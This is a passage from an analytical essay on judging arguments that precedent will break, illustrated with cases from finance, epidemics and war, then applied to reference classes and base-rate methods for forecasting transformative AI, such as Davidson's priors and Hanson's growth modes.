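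It is less clear whether the advantage of large adjustments carries over to "this time is different" arguments. In the sales data, a typical upward change was about 20 percent, so a "large" one could mean selling 1,300 boxes instead of 1,000. The studies did not include predictions as extreme as the whole economy growing ten times as fast. A planner who expects a promotion to raise sales can also look up earlier promotions, so even a large departure from the software's forecast has a base rate.

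The direction of the bias may also differ between settings. Planners made their worst errors when they raised sales forecasts, which is the direction sales staff hope for. British officials who feared German bombing overestimated it, while American officials who hoped house prices would hold up underestimated the risk of a fall. A forecaster should therefore be most suspicious of an adjustment toward what the people around them want or fear, whether it predicts a break from the past or a continuation of it.

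## How to test an argument that precedent will not hold

A forecaster who distrusts their own hopes and fears still has to judge whether a particular argument for a break from precedent is sound. Famous cases from finance, technology, epidemics and war help show what a good argument looks like.

| Claim | Precedent it rejected | Mechanism it named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices are on a permanently high plateau (1929) | Booms that ended in crashes | Rising earnings, better management | False |
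| Internet shares are worth their price (1999) | Industry booms that crashed | The internet will change daily life | False, though the internet did |
| American house prices could fall nationwide (2005) | No such fall since the Depression | Fast growth in household debt | True |
| Nuclear electricity will be too cheap to meter (1954) | Electricity had always been worth metering | The energy in uranium | False |
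| Solar power will far outgrow official projections (2009) | Solar's tiny share of electricity | Costs that fall as production grows | True |
| Automation will break the link between jobs and income (1964) | Earlier machines, which left total employment intact | Computers and automatic machines | False so far |
| Motor vehicles will replace horses (1900s) | Horses had survived the railways | Engines that could do short-distance and farm work | True |
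| Swine flu will cause a deadly pandemic within a year (1976) | New strains that faded | Resemblance to the 1918 virus | False |
| The Ebola outbreak is unprecedented (2014) | Outbreaks of about 400 cases at most | Spread to several places, including a large city | True |
| COVID-19 will spread worldwide (February 2020) | SARS, which health workers stopped | Infection without symptoms | True |
| A great European war has become impossible (1899) | Centuries of such wars | Firepower that favours defenders | False, though the trenches came |
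| Bombing will kill 600,000 people in Britain in 60 days (1937) | 1,413 air-raid deaths in the First World War | Larger bomber fleets | False, though 60,000 died in the whole war |
| Russia will invade Ukraine (February 2022) | The build-up of spring 2021, which ended without an invasion | Troops and blood supplies near the border | True |

Most of the failed claims were based on something real, such as the energy in uranium. People mostly misjudged how much effect it would have or which outcome it would change.

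A good argument can fail for different reasons in each of the four fields. A share price may already reflect the argument, whereas a cheaper solar panel stays cheaper even if everyone expected it. In an epidemic, people change their behaviour when they hear a warning. A war depends on a few decisions, so a sound argument about its costs fails if one leader doesn't believe it.

Six of the thirteen claims came true, but this is not a general success rate, because the cases are famous and a different selection would give a different figure. A judge could also reach the opposite verdict on several of the claims by choosing another precedent or outcome.

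### Why patterns break

Economists call a lasting change in the relationships behind their data a *structural break*. In the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that many such changes cause little systematic error in forecasts. The most damaging is a *location shift*, a change in the average level that a quantity tends to return to.

Suppose an economy's average growth drops from 2 percent a year to zero. A model fitted to the old data keeps predicting a return to 2 percent, so its forecasts are too high by an average of two percentage points until somebody corrects it. If growth instead becomes more erratic around the same 2 percent average, the errors get larger but tend to cancel out.

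British output fell by about 6 percent in 2008 and 2009. Models that fitted the previous fifty years well made large errors in the same direction, because their forecasts returned growth to its old average. Adding the latest error to the next forecast removed most of this bias. In calm periods, however, most errors are noise, and correcting for them makes forecasts worse. The correction also works only after the old pattern has broken. To predict a break, a forecaster needs information about its cause early enough to use it, and the history of the old pattern may not contain any.

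The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained when to expect a pattern to fail. In the data he discussed, higher inflation went with higher output and lower unemployment, and many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanent inflation. Lucas argued that the pattern depended on surprise. A business that sees its own price rise can't tell at once whether demand for its product has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more. In simplified form, his model is:

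output above normal = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If *k* is 0.5 and people expect 2 percent inflation, then 4 percent inflation raises output 1 percent above normal. Once people expect 4 percent, the same inflation no longer raises output. The link between inflation and output looks reliable while average inflation is steady, but disappears when a government tries to exploit it.

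According to the *Lucas critique*, a pattern that depends on people's decisions will change when the conditions behind those decisions change. For example, Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit could have 4.5 times the effect if firms expected it to be temporary rather than permanent, because they would hurry to use it. But he thought the critique only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts, and Keynesian economists have disputed how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s it explains.

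American house prices before 2008 may be another example. Lenders who believed prices never fell nationwide could lend more freely to borrowers who could repay only if prices kept rising. Those loans made a nationwide fall more likely.

### Five tests

This research suggests that a forecaster should ask what caused the old pattern as well as how long it has lasted. The research and the cases in the table lead to five questions.

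*Can the forecaster name the constraint that kept the old pattern in place, and show that it has gone?* Anyone who predicted before 1919 that aeroplanes would soon beat ships across the Atlantic could point to short range as the obstacle and show that range was increasing.

Epidemiologists can sometimes write the constraint as a formula. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, did so for SARS a year after health workers had stopped it. Let *R*₀ be the number of people each patient infects at the start of an outbreak, and let θ be the share of those infections that happen without symptoms or before they appear. Isolating everyone with symptoms, perfectly and at once, stops the outbreak only if:

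θ × *R*₀ < 1

For SARS, θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, was below 11 percent. If *R*₀ was 3, a hundred patients would infect 300 people, fewer than 33 of them before falling ill, and isolating patients once they had symptoms could prevent the rest. For pandemic influenza, Fraser and colleagues put θ at 30 to 50 percent.

*Avian Influenza*, a 2008 article, used the same contrast to warn that isolating patients would work less well against a bird flu pandemic than it had against SARS. This was right about influenza, but it fails the test as an argument that H5N1 would cause a pandemic, because H5N1 hardly ever passed from one person to another and nobody had shown that this had changed.

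One test is whether the new mechanism is already at work and has been measured. The argument for cheap solar power passed in 2009 because solar had a long price record, while the argument for cheap nuclear power failed in 1954 because nuclear had none. The test can be too strict, though. The claim that one bomb could destroy a city would have failed until July 1945, a month before Hiroshima, because nobody had yet measured a nuclear explosion.

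*Is the mechanism large enough to change the outcome?* The argument that motor vehicles would replace horses passes this test, since they could take over nearly all of a horse's work. The British forecast of air-raid deaths fails it, because the threat from bombers was real but officials greatly overestimated the damage they could do.

One test is whether the evidence for a break with precedent bears on the specific outcome being forecast. Russian blood supplies near the Ukrainian border were evidence that Russia would invade, but not that it would win. The growth of the internet was weak evidence that internet shares were worth their price in 1999. Even closely linked outcomes, such as output and unemployment, can change in different proportions from one case to the next. In the British recession of 1991 and 1992, output fell 2 percent and unemployment rose from 7 to 10 percent. Someone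 who foresaw the 6 percent fall in output in 2008 and 2009, and assumed the same ratio, would have expected unemployment to rise by 9 points. It rose by 2.5 points, from 5.5 to 8 percent.

*Is it clear what would refute the claim, and by when?* Redfield's statement in 2024 that a bird flu pandemic was a matter of when, not if, fails this test because it sets no deadline. Fisher's forecast in October 1929 that shares would be a good deal higher within a few months passes, though it was badly wrong. A date and a threshold make it possible to score a claim, but they are hardly evidence that it is true.

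### Two alarms, judged by what people knew

COVID-19 in February 2020 and swine flu in March 1976 do about equally well on these tests, although only COVID-19 became a pandemic.

| Test | COVID-19, end of February 2020 | Swine flu, March 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint gone? | Unclear: doctors had reported infection without symptoms, but not how common it was | Probably: most people under 50 seemed to lack immunity |
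| Mechanism at work? | Yes: growing outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea | Yes: more than 200 soldiers infected |
| Large enough? | Probably: each patient infected two or more others | Unclear: no known spread beyond one army base |
| Right outcome? | Yes | Yes for a pandemic, but not for how deadly it would be |
| Refutable, with a date? | Yes: 40 to 70 percent of people infected within a year | Yes: a pandemic by the following winter |

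The main doubt about COVID-19 was whether isolation would work as it had for SARS. Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues published a simulation, *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, on 28 February 2020. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether people could pass on the virus before they had symptoms. Their baseline scenario assumed an *R*₀ of 2.5, with 15 percent of transmission occurring before symptoms (θ). Each case would then infect an average of 0.375 people before showing symptoms. Since that is below 1, perfect isolation from the onset of symptoms would have stopped the outbreak in this scenario.

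In practice, isolation takes time and misses some people. In the simulations, health workers had to trace more than 70 percent of contacts to stop most outbreaks when *R*₀ was 2.5, and more than 90 percent when it was 3.5. For outbreaks that began with 40 cases, control was feasible at either value only when less than 1 percent of transmission occurred before symptoms. Hellewell and colleagues still concluded that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios. But their model assumed that isolation always worked once it began and set no limit on how many contacts health workers could trace.

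Even a forecaster who accepted that conclusion had good reason to expect a pandemic. The conclusion was about a single new outbreak, but *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (He, 2020) reports that the virus had reached at least 51 countries and territories by 28 February. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of containing its outbreak, the chance that all would succeed was only 7 percent (0.95^51). One failure could also send the virus back to places that had contained it.

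In his 1976 memo recommending vaccination, Sencer wrote that Americans under 50 were probably susceptible to the new virus. The size of the threat was doubtful, because the soldiers at Fort Dix lived in crowded barracks and investigators had found no spread outside the base. The experts who privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 percent gave this evidence about the right weight.

Counting how many questions each alarm passed would not have distinguished them, because each had one seriously doubtful answer. The news that followed was more useful. More and more countries reported COVID-19, while the search for swine flu outside Fort Dix found nothing.

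A claim can also look likely on each test and still be unlikely overall. For the break to happen as the argument predicts, the constraint must be gone, and the new mechanism must work, be large enough and affect the right outcome. If a forecaster gives each condition an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 41 percent (0.8^4).

### The rock that is almost always right

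A forecaster could skip these tests and deny every claim of a break. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people who do this. A security guard learns that every noise is the wind and stops checking for robbers. A futurist says that no new technology will change anything and gets the best Brier score. Each is right 99.9 percent of the time, and a rock with the answer written on it could replace either of them.

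In Alexander's longest example, a volcano has a one in a thousand chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes worry about odd-looking lava. Their rivals secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident, so after 500 years only the rivals are left when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

Alexander also worries about false confidence. Someone who starts out 99.9 percent sure may ask several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999 percent sure. If the experts would have said the same thing whatever the evidence, their answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast.

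The rock is still a reasonable place to start, since most of the people who overruled formulas in the previous section did worse than the formulas. But Alexander is right that ordinary scoring hardly distinguishes it from real expertise. Suppose that eruptions happen in 1 year out of 1,000, and that an honest expert sees odd lava before 90 percent of them and in 1 percent of quiet years. After seeing it, she should put the chance of an eruption at about 8 percent. Her long-run Brier score is 0.00093, and the rock's is 0.00100. But in any period without an eruption, the rock's score is a perfect zero, which is better than hers. The chance of 500 years without an eruption is 61 percent (0.999^500).

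On the measure that Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts, the expert scores 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 if she warns whenever she sees odd lava, and the rock scores zero. In *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, Ebert and Milne (2022) argue that Peirce's is the only existing skill score that suits rare and severe events, partly because it penalizes a miss more than a false alarm. They compare two sets of 511 forecasts, each with five correct warnings and six errors. The set with one miss and five false alarms scores 0.82, and the set with five misses and one false alarm scores 0.50, although both are 98.8 percent accurate.

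Despite this expert's high Peirce score, about eleven of every twelve of the expert's warnings would be false, so the queen must still decide whether an 8 percent chance of an eruption justifies leaving the island.

Rewarding people only for the disasters they predicted would be a mistake too. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and three forecasters. The first made the best use of the available information, the second always predicted the long-run average, and the third, an "extremist", added a large constant to the first one's forecast.

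| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster was by far the worst overall but looked best to anyone who checked only the extreme outcomes. The public often judges forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists.

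Lerch and colleagues recommend keeping every case and giving more weight to the questions that matter. For epidemics, one could ask for the probability that deaths will exceed 10,000, 100,000 and so on, and add up the Brier scores for all thresholds above a chosen level *r*:

score = ∫ from *r* to ∞ of (*F*(*z*) − *I*(*z*))² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and *I*(*z*) is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The score includes small outbreaks, so a forecaster who always predicts disaster is penalized for each one. In the simulation, the extremist scored worst, at 0.575. The best forecast scored 0.018 and the long-run average 0.019, so even a score designed for extremes may need many cases to detect real skill.

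Statisticians disagree about how much the weighting helps. Lerch and colleagues found that an ordinary score often identified the better forecaster at least as reliably as a weighted one. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends weighting for forecasts that are good on the outcomes of interest and poor on others. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar method for single-number forecasts.

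### Tests written after the results

The five tests come from cases whose results were already known, so we should expect them to fit those cases. Anyone who knows that solar power succeeded and nuclear power disappointed can find a difference between them, and some differences will separate successes from failures by chance. Phrases such as "large enough" also leave room for hindsight. Someone who knows that COVID-19 spread will judge the evidence of February 2020 less cautiously than Hellewell and colleagues did.

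The constraint on SARS has better support. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggested in 2023 that SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19 because of when symptoms appeared. Fraser and colleagues had published the same condition 16 years before COVID-19, so this explanation deserves less suspicion than one first proposed after the event.

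The tests also apply only to arguments that someone has made, so forecasters can't use them to detect a break from precedent that nobody has predicted. A forecaster who waits until the mechanism has been measured may also recognize a fast epidemic too late.

To evaluate these tests fairly, researchers could take claims from forecasting tournaments and have judges apply the tests without knowing the results. They could then compare how often claims passed each test when precedent broke and when it held. The ratio of those two rates would be the test's likelihood ratio. Without such a trial, a forecaster can only guess how much a pass should change the odds that precedent will break.

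## Choosing a reference class for transformative AI

A forecaster who tests a "this time is different" argument also has to know which precedent would be broken. People have compared transformative AI with electricity, with other long research projects, with the Industrial Revolution and with earlier predictions about AI. The resulting forecasts range from almost no chance of transformative AI in the next ten years to its probable arrival this century.

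### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, and his doctor can't decide from these figures alone whether to send him there.

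The *reference class problem* is that every case belongs to many classes with different base rates. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if there are enough data on them. But each narrowing leaves fewer cases, and the advice doesn't specify how few is too few. It also fails when nobody has data on the combined class.

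Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probability as degree of belief. He suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith then has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" chance. This resolves the philosophical problem but doesn't tell Smith which probability to use when deciding whether to go.

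A forecaster who makes thousands of predictions, such as a bank assessing loans, can check them against many groupings of borrowers and correct the errors. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that such statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem but can't solve it for an individual case. Transformative AI is an individual case, and the narrowest class that contains it has no other members.

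| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 24 by one count, of which at most four helped change the rate of world growth | Gradual spread over decades, with at most a 1 in 6 chance of a change like the Industrial Revolution |
| Ambitious research goals | Successes that took a median of 75 years | About 2.6% in the next ten years |
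| Changes in world growth, counted by years | Two in about 10,000 years | About 0.2% in the next ten years |
| Changes in world growth, counted by how often the economy doubles | Two, after seven to nine doublings each | Likely within a century |
| Announcements that human-level AI is near | Every date so far has passed without it | The next announcement is probably wrong too |

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people come to use throughout the economy, such as steam power or electricity. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published the list of 24 in 2005. The four exceptions are the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the steam engine and the factory system, which belong to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

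The research and announcement rows overlap because both reflect the same decades of failure to build human-level AI, so a forecaster shouldn't lower the estimate separately for each.

The two rows on world growth use the same two events but give very different forecasts. Forecasters who agree on a reference class still have to decide whether to count by years or by something else.

### Seventy years of failed attempts

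In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson made the most careful attempt to forecast AI from the record of research projects. He forecast *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI is not quite the same as transformative AI, because it could exist for some time before the economy changed.

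Tom Davidson asked when someone should expect AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had learned each year only how much effort researchers had put in and that they had not yet succeeded.

The traditional answer is a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, and we know nothing else, its chance of happening in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten, which is too high to believe for an ambitious research project. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. With trials of one month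 instead of one year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99 percent.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50 percent with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of serious work. If this is *f*, then after *n* failed years:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

The initial belief in the formula can be read as imaginary experience. If *f* is 1/300, the forecaster begins as if he had seen 300 years of such research with one success. The 70 real years of failure from 1956 to 2026 bring the total to one success in 370 years, so the chance for the next year is 1/370.

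For ten years, we multiply the chances of failing each time:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

Nearly everything cancels, leaving a 97.4 percent chance of ten more failures and a 2.6 percent chance of AGI.

| First-trial probability | Next year, after 70 failures | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
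| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

The table shows that 70 years of failure matter much less than people tend to assume. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they lower the yearly chance of AGI by only about a fifth. Someone who considers AGI very unlikely in the next decade must have thought from the start that it would take many centuries, and needs a reason for that belief beyond the decades of failed attempts.

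The forecast therefore depends mainly on *f*, which in turn depends on the choice of reference class. Of the four classes Davidson used, he considered the most relevant to be technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, but because he had picked successes, he preferred a cautious estimate of 1/300. For notable mathematical conjectures, he used about 1/170, AI Impacts' estimate of the chance that an unsolved one is solved in a given year. He used the other two classes, past technologies that transformed society and technologies that scientists are trying to build now, to set upper limits of around 1/100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and favored a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

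### Counting researchers and computing instead of years

In another version of the calculation, each trial is a 1 percent increase in the total research done so far, because a year in which ten thousand people work on AI should count for more than a year in which fifty do. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research in general. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about 2.5 years in an ordinary field.

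This increases both the number of past failures and the number of future attempts. Seventy years of AI research count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten count as about 25. If *f* is 1/300 for an ordinary year, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5 percent. That is nearly double the earlier result, because the number of trials in the decade more than doubles while the extra failures lower the chance per trial by less than a quarter.

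Measuring trials in computing power raises the estimate further. Each trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing ever used to develop an AI system. In 2021 this amount was growing quickly because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them. A later starting date also raises the estimate. If nobody could have built AGI before computers approached the power of the brain, the failures of the 1960s are hardly evidence about its difficulty now.

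| What counts as a trial | Central estimate of AGI by 2036, made in 2021 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 4% | 1–10% |
| A 1% increase in research | 8% | 2–15% |
| A 1% increase in computing | 15% | 2–25% |

Davidson gave these three versions equal weight, set aside 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. He also calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025, as turned out to be the case.

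Even that figure is out of date. He assumed in his cautious scenario that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million in 2036, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Many of the trials expected by 2036 have therefore already happened without producing AGI, and more will follow. Anyone using the computing version today needs to recalculate both the number of trials that have failed and the number still to come.

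A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the method, objected that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning and called the framework useless. The commenter is right that research isn't a series of lottery draws, but the trials are mostly a convenient way to describe a belief about how much total effort AGI will take. If we choose *f* so that the chance of success in the first 20 years is 10 percent, the forecast is nearly the same whether each trial is a month or a year.

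The formula also oddly makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, since the chance falls every year after that. Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays the same, the estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred, so the oddity doesn't inflate the original estimate.

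A bigger problem is that the method ignores what AI can already do. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term numbers too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. In 2026, with AI agents doing work that would take a skilled programmer a day, it more likely makes them too low. He meant his estimate as a starting point to update on such evidence.

### A precedent for breaking with precedent

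Most people who use history to forecast AI expect it to change the world less than enthusiasts think, but the economist Robin Hanson used history to argue the opposite. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economist Brad De Long had estimated it from population, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence.

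Hanson found that a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, fit the data well. His preferred version has three:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

He combined an old mode *x* with a new mode *y* by the formula:

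output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The new mode takes over abruptly when *a* is large and gradually when it is close to zero. The estimates were 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry. The low estimate for industry is why the industrial mode "begins to dominate" only in 2020, long after the first factories.

Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. If the next mode speeds up by a similar factor, the economy will double every one to two weeks. If industry lasts for as many doublings as the earlier modes, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson accepted that these forecasts sound fantastic, but pointed out that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

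By this argument, someone who expects growth to continue at 3 percent a year is the one claiming that this time is different. The argument has several weaknesses, and its forecast depends heavily on the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson announced an early version that put the next doubling time between one month and four years. He also became more cautious. In May 2000 he wrote that the conclusion was hard to escape, but in the abstract of his final version he wrote that the evidence "weakly" suggests it.

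Hanson checked his models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. A simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model, which produced the two-week estimate, predicted only 22-fold growth.

In the preferred model, growth at the midpoint of a transition is the average of the old and new rates, which for 2020 means about 5.7 percent a year. But in the decade before the pandemic, the world economy grew by only 3 to 4 percent a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise notes that growth over the past half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend, although that trend supports the possibility of a large acceleration.

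The most serious objection is that the argument rests on only two transitions, or three if we count the one from animal brain growth to human hunting, as Hanson does. The two speed-ups, by factors of 144 and 246, could easily be similar by chance, and they are a poor guide to how much a further one might differ.

The numbers are also doubtful. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced a standard set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long's series, and so Hanson's, relies on the same estimates for the start of farming. Garfinkel was examining a different theory, that growth had accelerated smoothly for thousands of years, and found little support for it. He thought a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well, and in that case there would be no sequence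 to extrapolate from.

### Growth without modes

Smooth acceleration still has defenders. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that a model with three separate modes has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better, yet it fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly. David Roodman, an economist who has modelled the same history, used a single equation:

growth rate = *s* × output^*B*

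The growth rate is constant if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster and output reaches infinity at a definite date. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman put *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. Starting from growth of 3 percent a year, output would reach infinity in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Output can't become infinite, so something must change before then. Roodman's full model includes random shocks and uses the whole record. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50 percent chance that world growth will reach 30 percent a year by 2043.

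In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The curve had fitted well for centuries because more people produced more food and more inventions, which supported still more people. This feedback stopped when families with higher incomes began having fewer children.

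According to growth theory, an economy's growth accelerates if it can use its output to produce more of whatever makes it grow. If AI could do the work of people, a company could turn its profits into more workers by buying computers, and the feedback that once sped up growth might return. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), draws on this idea and also argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase in the growth rate.

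The long-run record predicts explosive growth only if AI can replace workers, including the researchers who produce new ideas, and the record can't show whether it will. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. He writes that this time may be different, but that it is "impossible to be sure".

### The quarrel over "the outside view"

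In 2008, Hanson debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about its dangers. Hanson relied on past changes in economic growth and expected the next one to spread through the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design had no close precedent, so forecasters had to reason about causes instead.

Yudkowsky later complained that people used "outside view" to end conversations. Someone picks a class in which nothing dramatic happened, places AI in it, and dismisses any argument about particulars as the bias that Kahneman warned about. An opponent picks another class, and neither can take the argument further. Yudkowsky pointed out that the method has succeeded when the new case is of the same kind as the past ones, such as when you predict how late you will finish your Christmas shopping from how late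 you finished in earlier years. He proposed that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only making an analogy.

The rule is useful against false precision, but it allows reference classes loose enough to admit almost anything. Wheat, steam engines and computers have so little in common that AI easily fits among them, and the base rate of such a loose class is weak evidence. Another participant objected that even "this Christmas will be like the last ten" is a judgment, though a much safer one than any about AI. That seems right, and it means that forecasters should give a base rate gradually less weight as the cases become less alike.

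In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they were using. He had heard the term used for reference classes, trend extrapolation, expert opinion, averaging several methods, and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He worried that people trusted everything else on this list because reference classes had done well in experiments. Garfinkel thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and feared that people who gave up bad base rates would replace them with something worse.

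Kokotajlo has the stronger case on AI. The evidence that formulas beat people comes from forecasters who dealt with hundreds of similar cases, so it doesn't support a hunch that AGI sounds too strange. Naming the specific method, instead of calling it an "outside view", also makes disagreements easier to locate. Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's equation are both outside views, as Roodman has remarked, so the label doesn't help anyone choose between them.

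### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known current argument for treating AI like earlier technologies is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Factories needed about forty years after the first power stations to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to also take decades, because companies, customers and regulators change slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

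They name a cause for the old pattern and give a reason to think it still applies, which most arguments from precedent don't do. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and power grids, and weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish training it without anyone else's permission.

Critics of comparing AI with earlier technologies expect the comparison to fail at the companies developing AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop. The resulting systems would make today's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. The group refers readers to its separate forecasts for its reasons. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not stop such a loop, but shortages of chips or the time needed for experiments might. Electric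 motors did not design better motors, so the history of electricity is little help in judging whether those limits would stop it.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, distinguish what AI can do from whether people deploy it and whether society changes as a result. General-purpose technologies are a reasonable reference class for deployment but a poor one for capability, which is closer to a research goal.

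Forecasts also depend on how the event is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The RAND report attributes the later date to the time needed for deployment. But respondents were told to consider only feasibility in both questions, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. A forecaster who argues over reference classes without defining the event can easily make a larger error than the choice of class would explain.

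### Can any evidence count against "AI is different"?

*But AI is Different*, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, objects to the way people reject precedent in arguments about AI risk. For example, if someone observes that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they reply that a superintelligent system would be more capable and more alien. If someone observes that a shortage of computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself, they reply that a smarter system would find a way around the shortage.

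The post calls this argument *self-sealing*, meaning no observation can count against it. Its proponents can say that superintelligence lies outside every reference class and that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and nobody has described the system in enough detail to rule out whatever difference the argument needs. The author thinks this explains why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

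The objection is sound against undated claims about superintelligence, because it is unclear what would refute them or by when. But it doesn't apply to every claim that AI will break the pattern. For example, AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that a self-improvement loop would occur within ten years, and that prediction will be wrong if no such loop has occurred by 2035.

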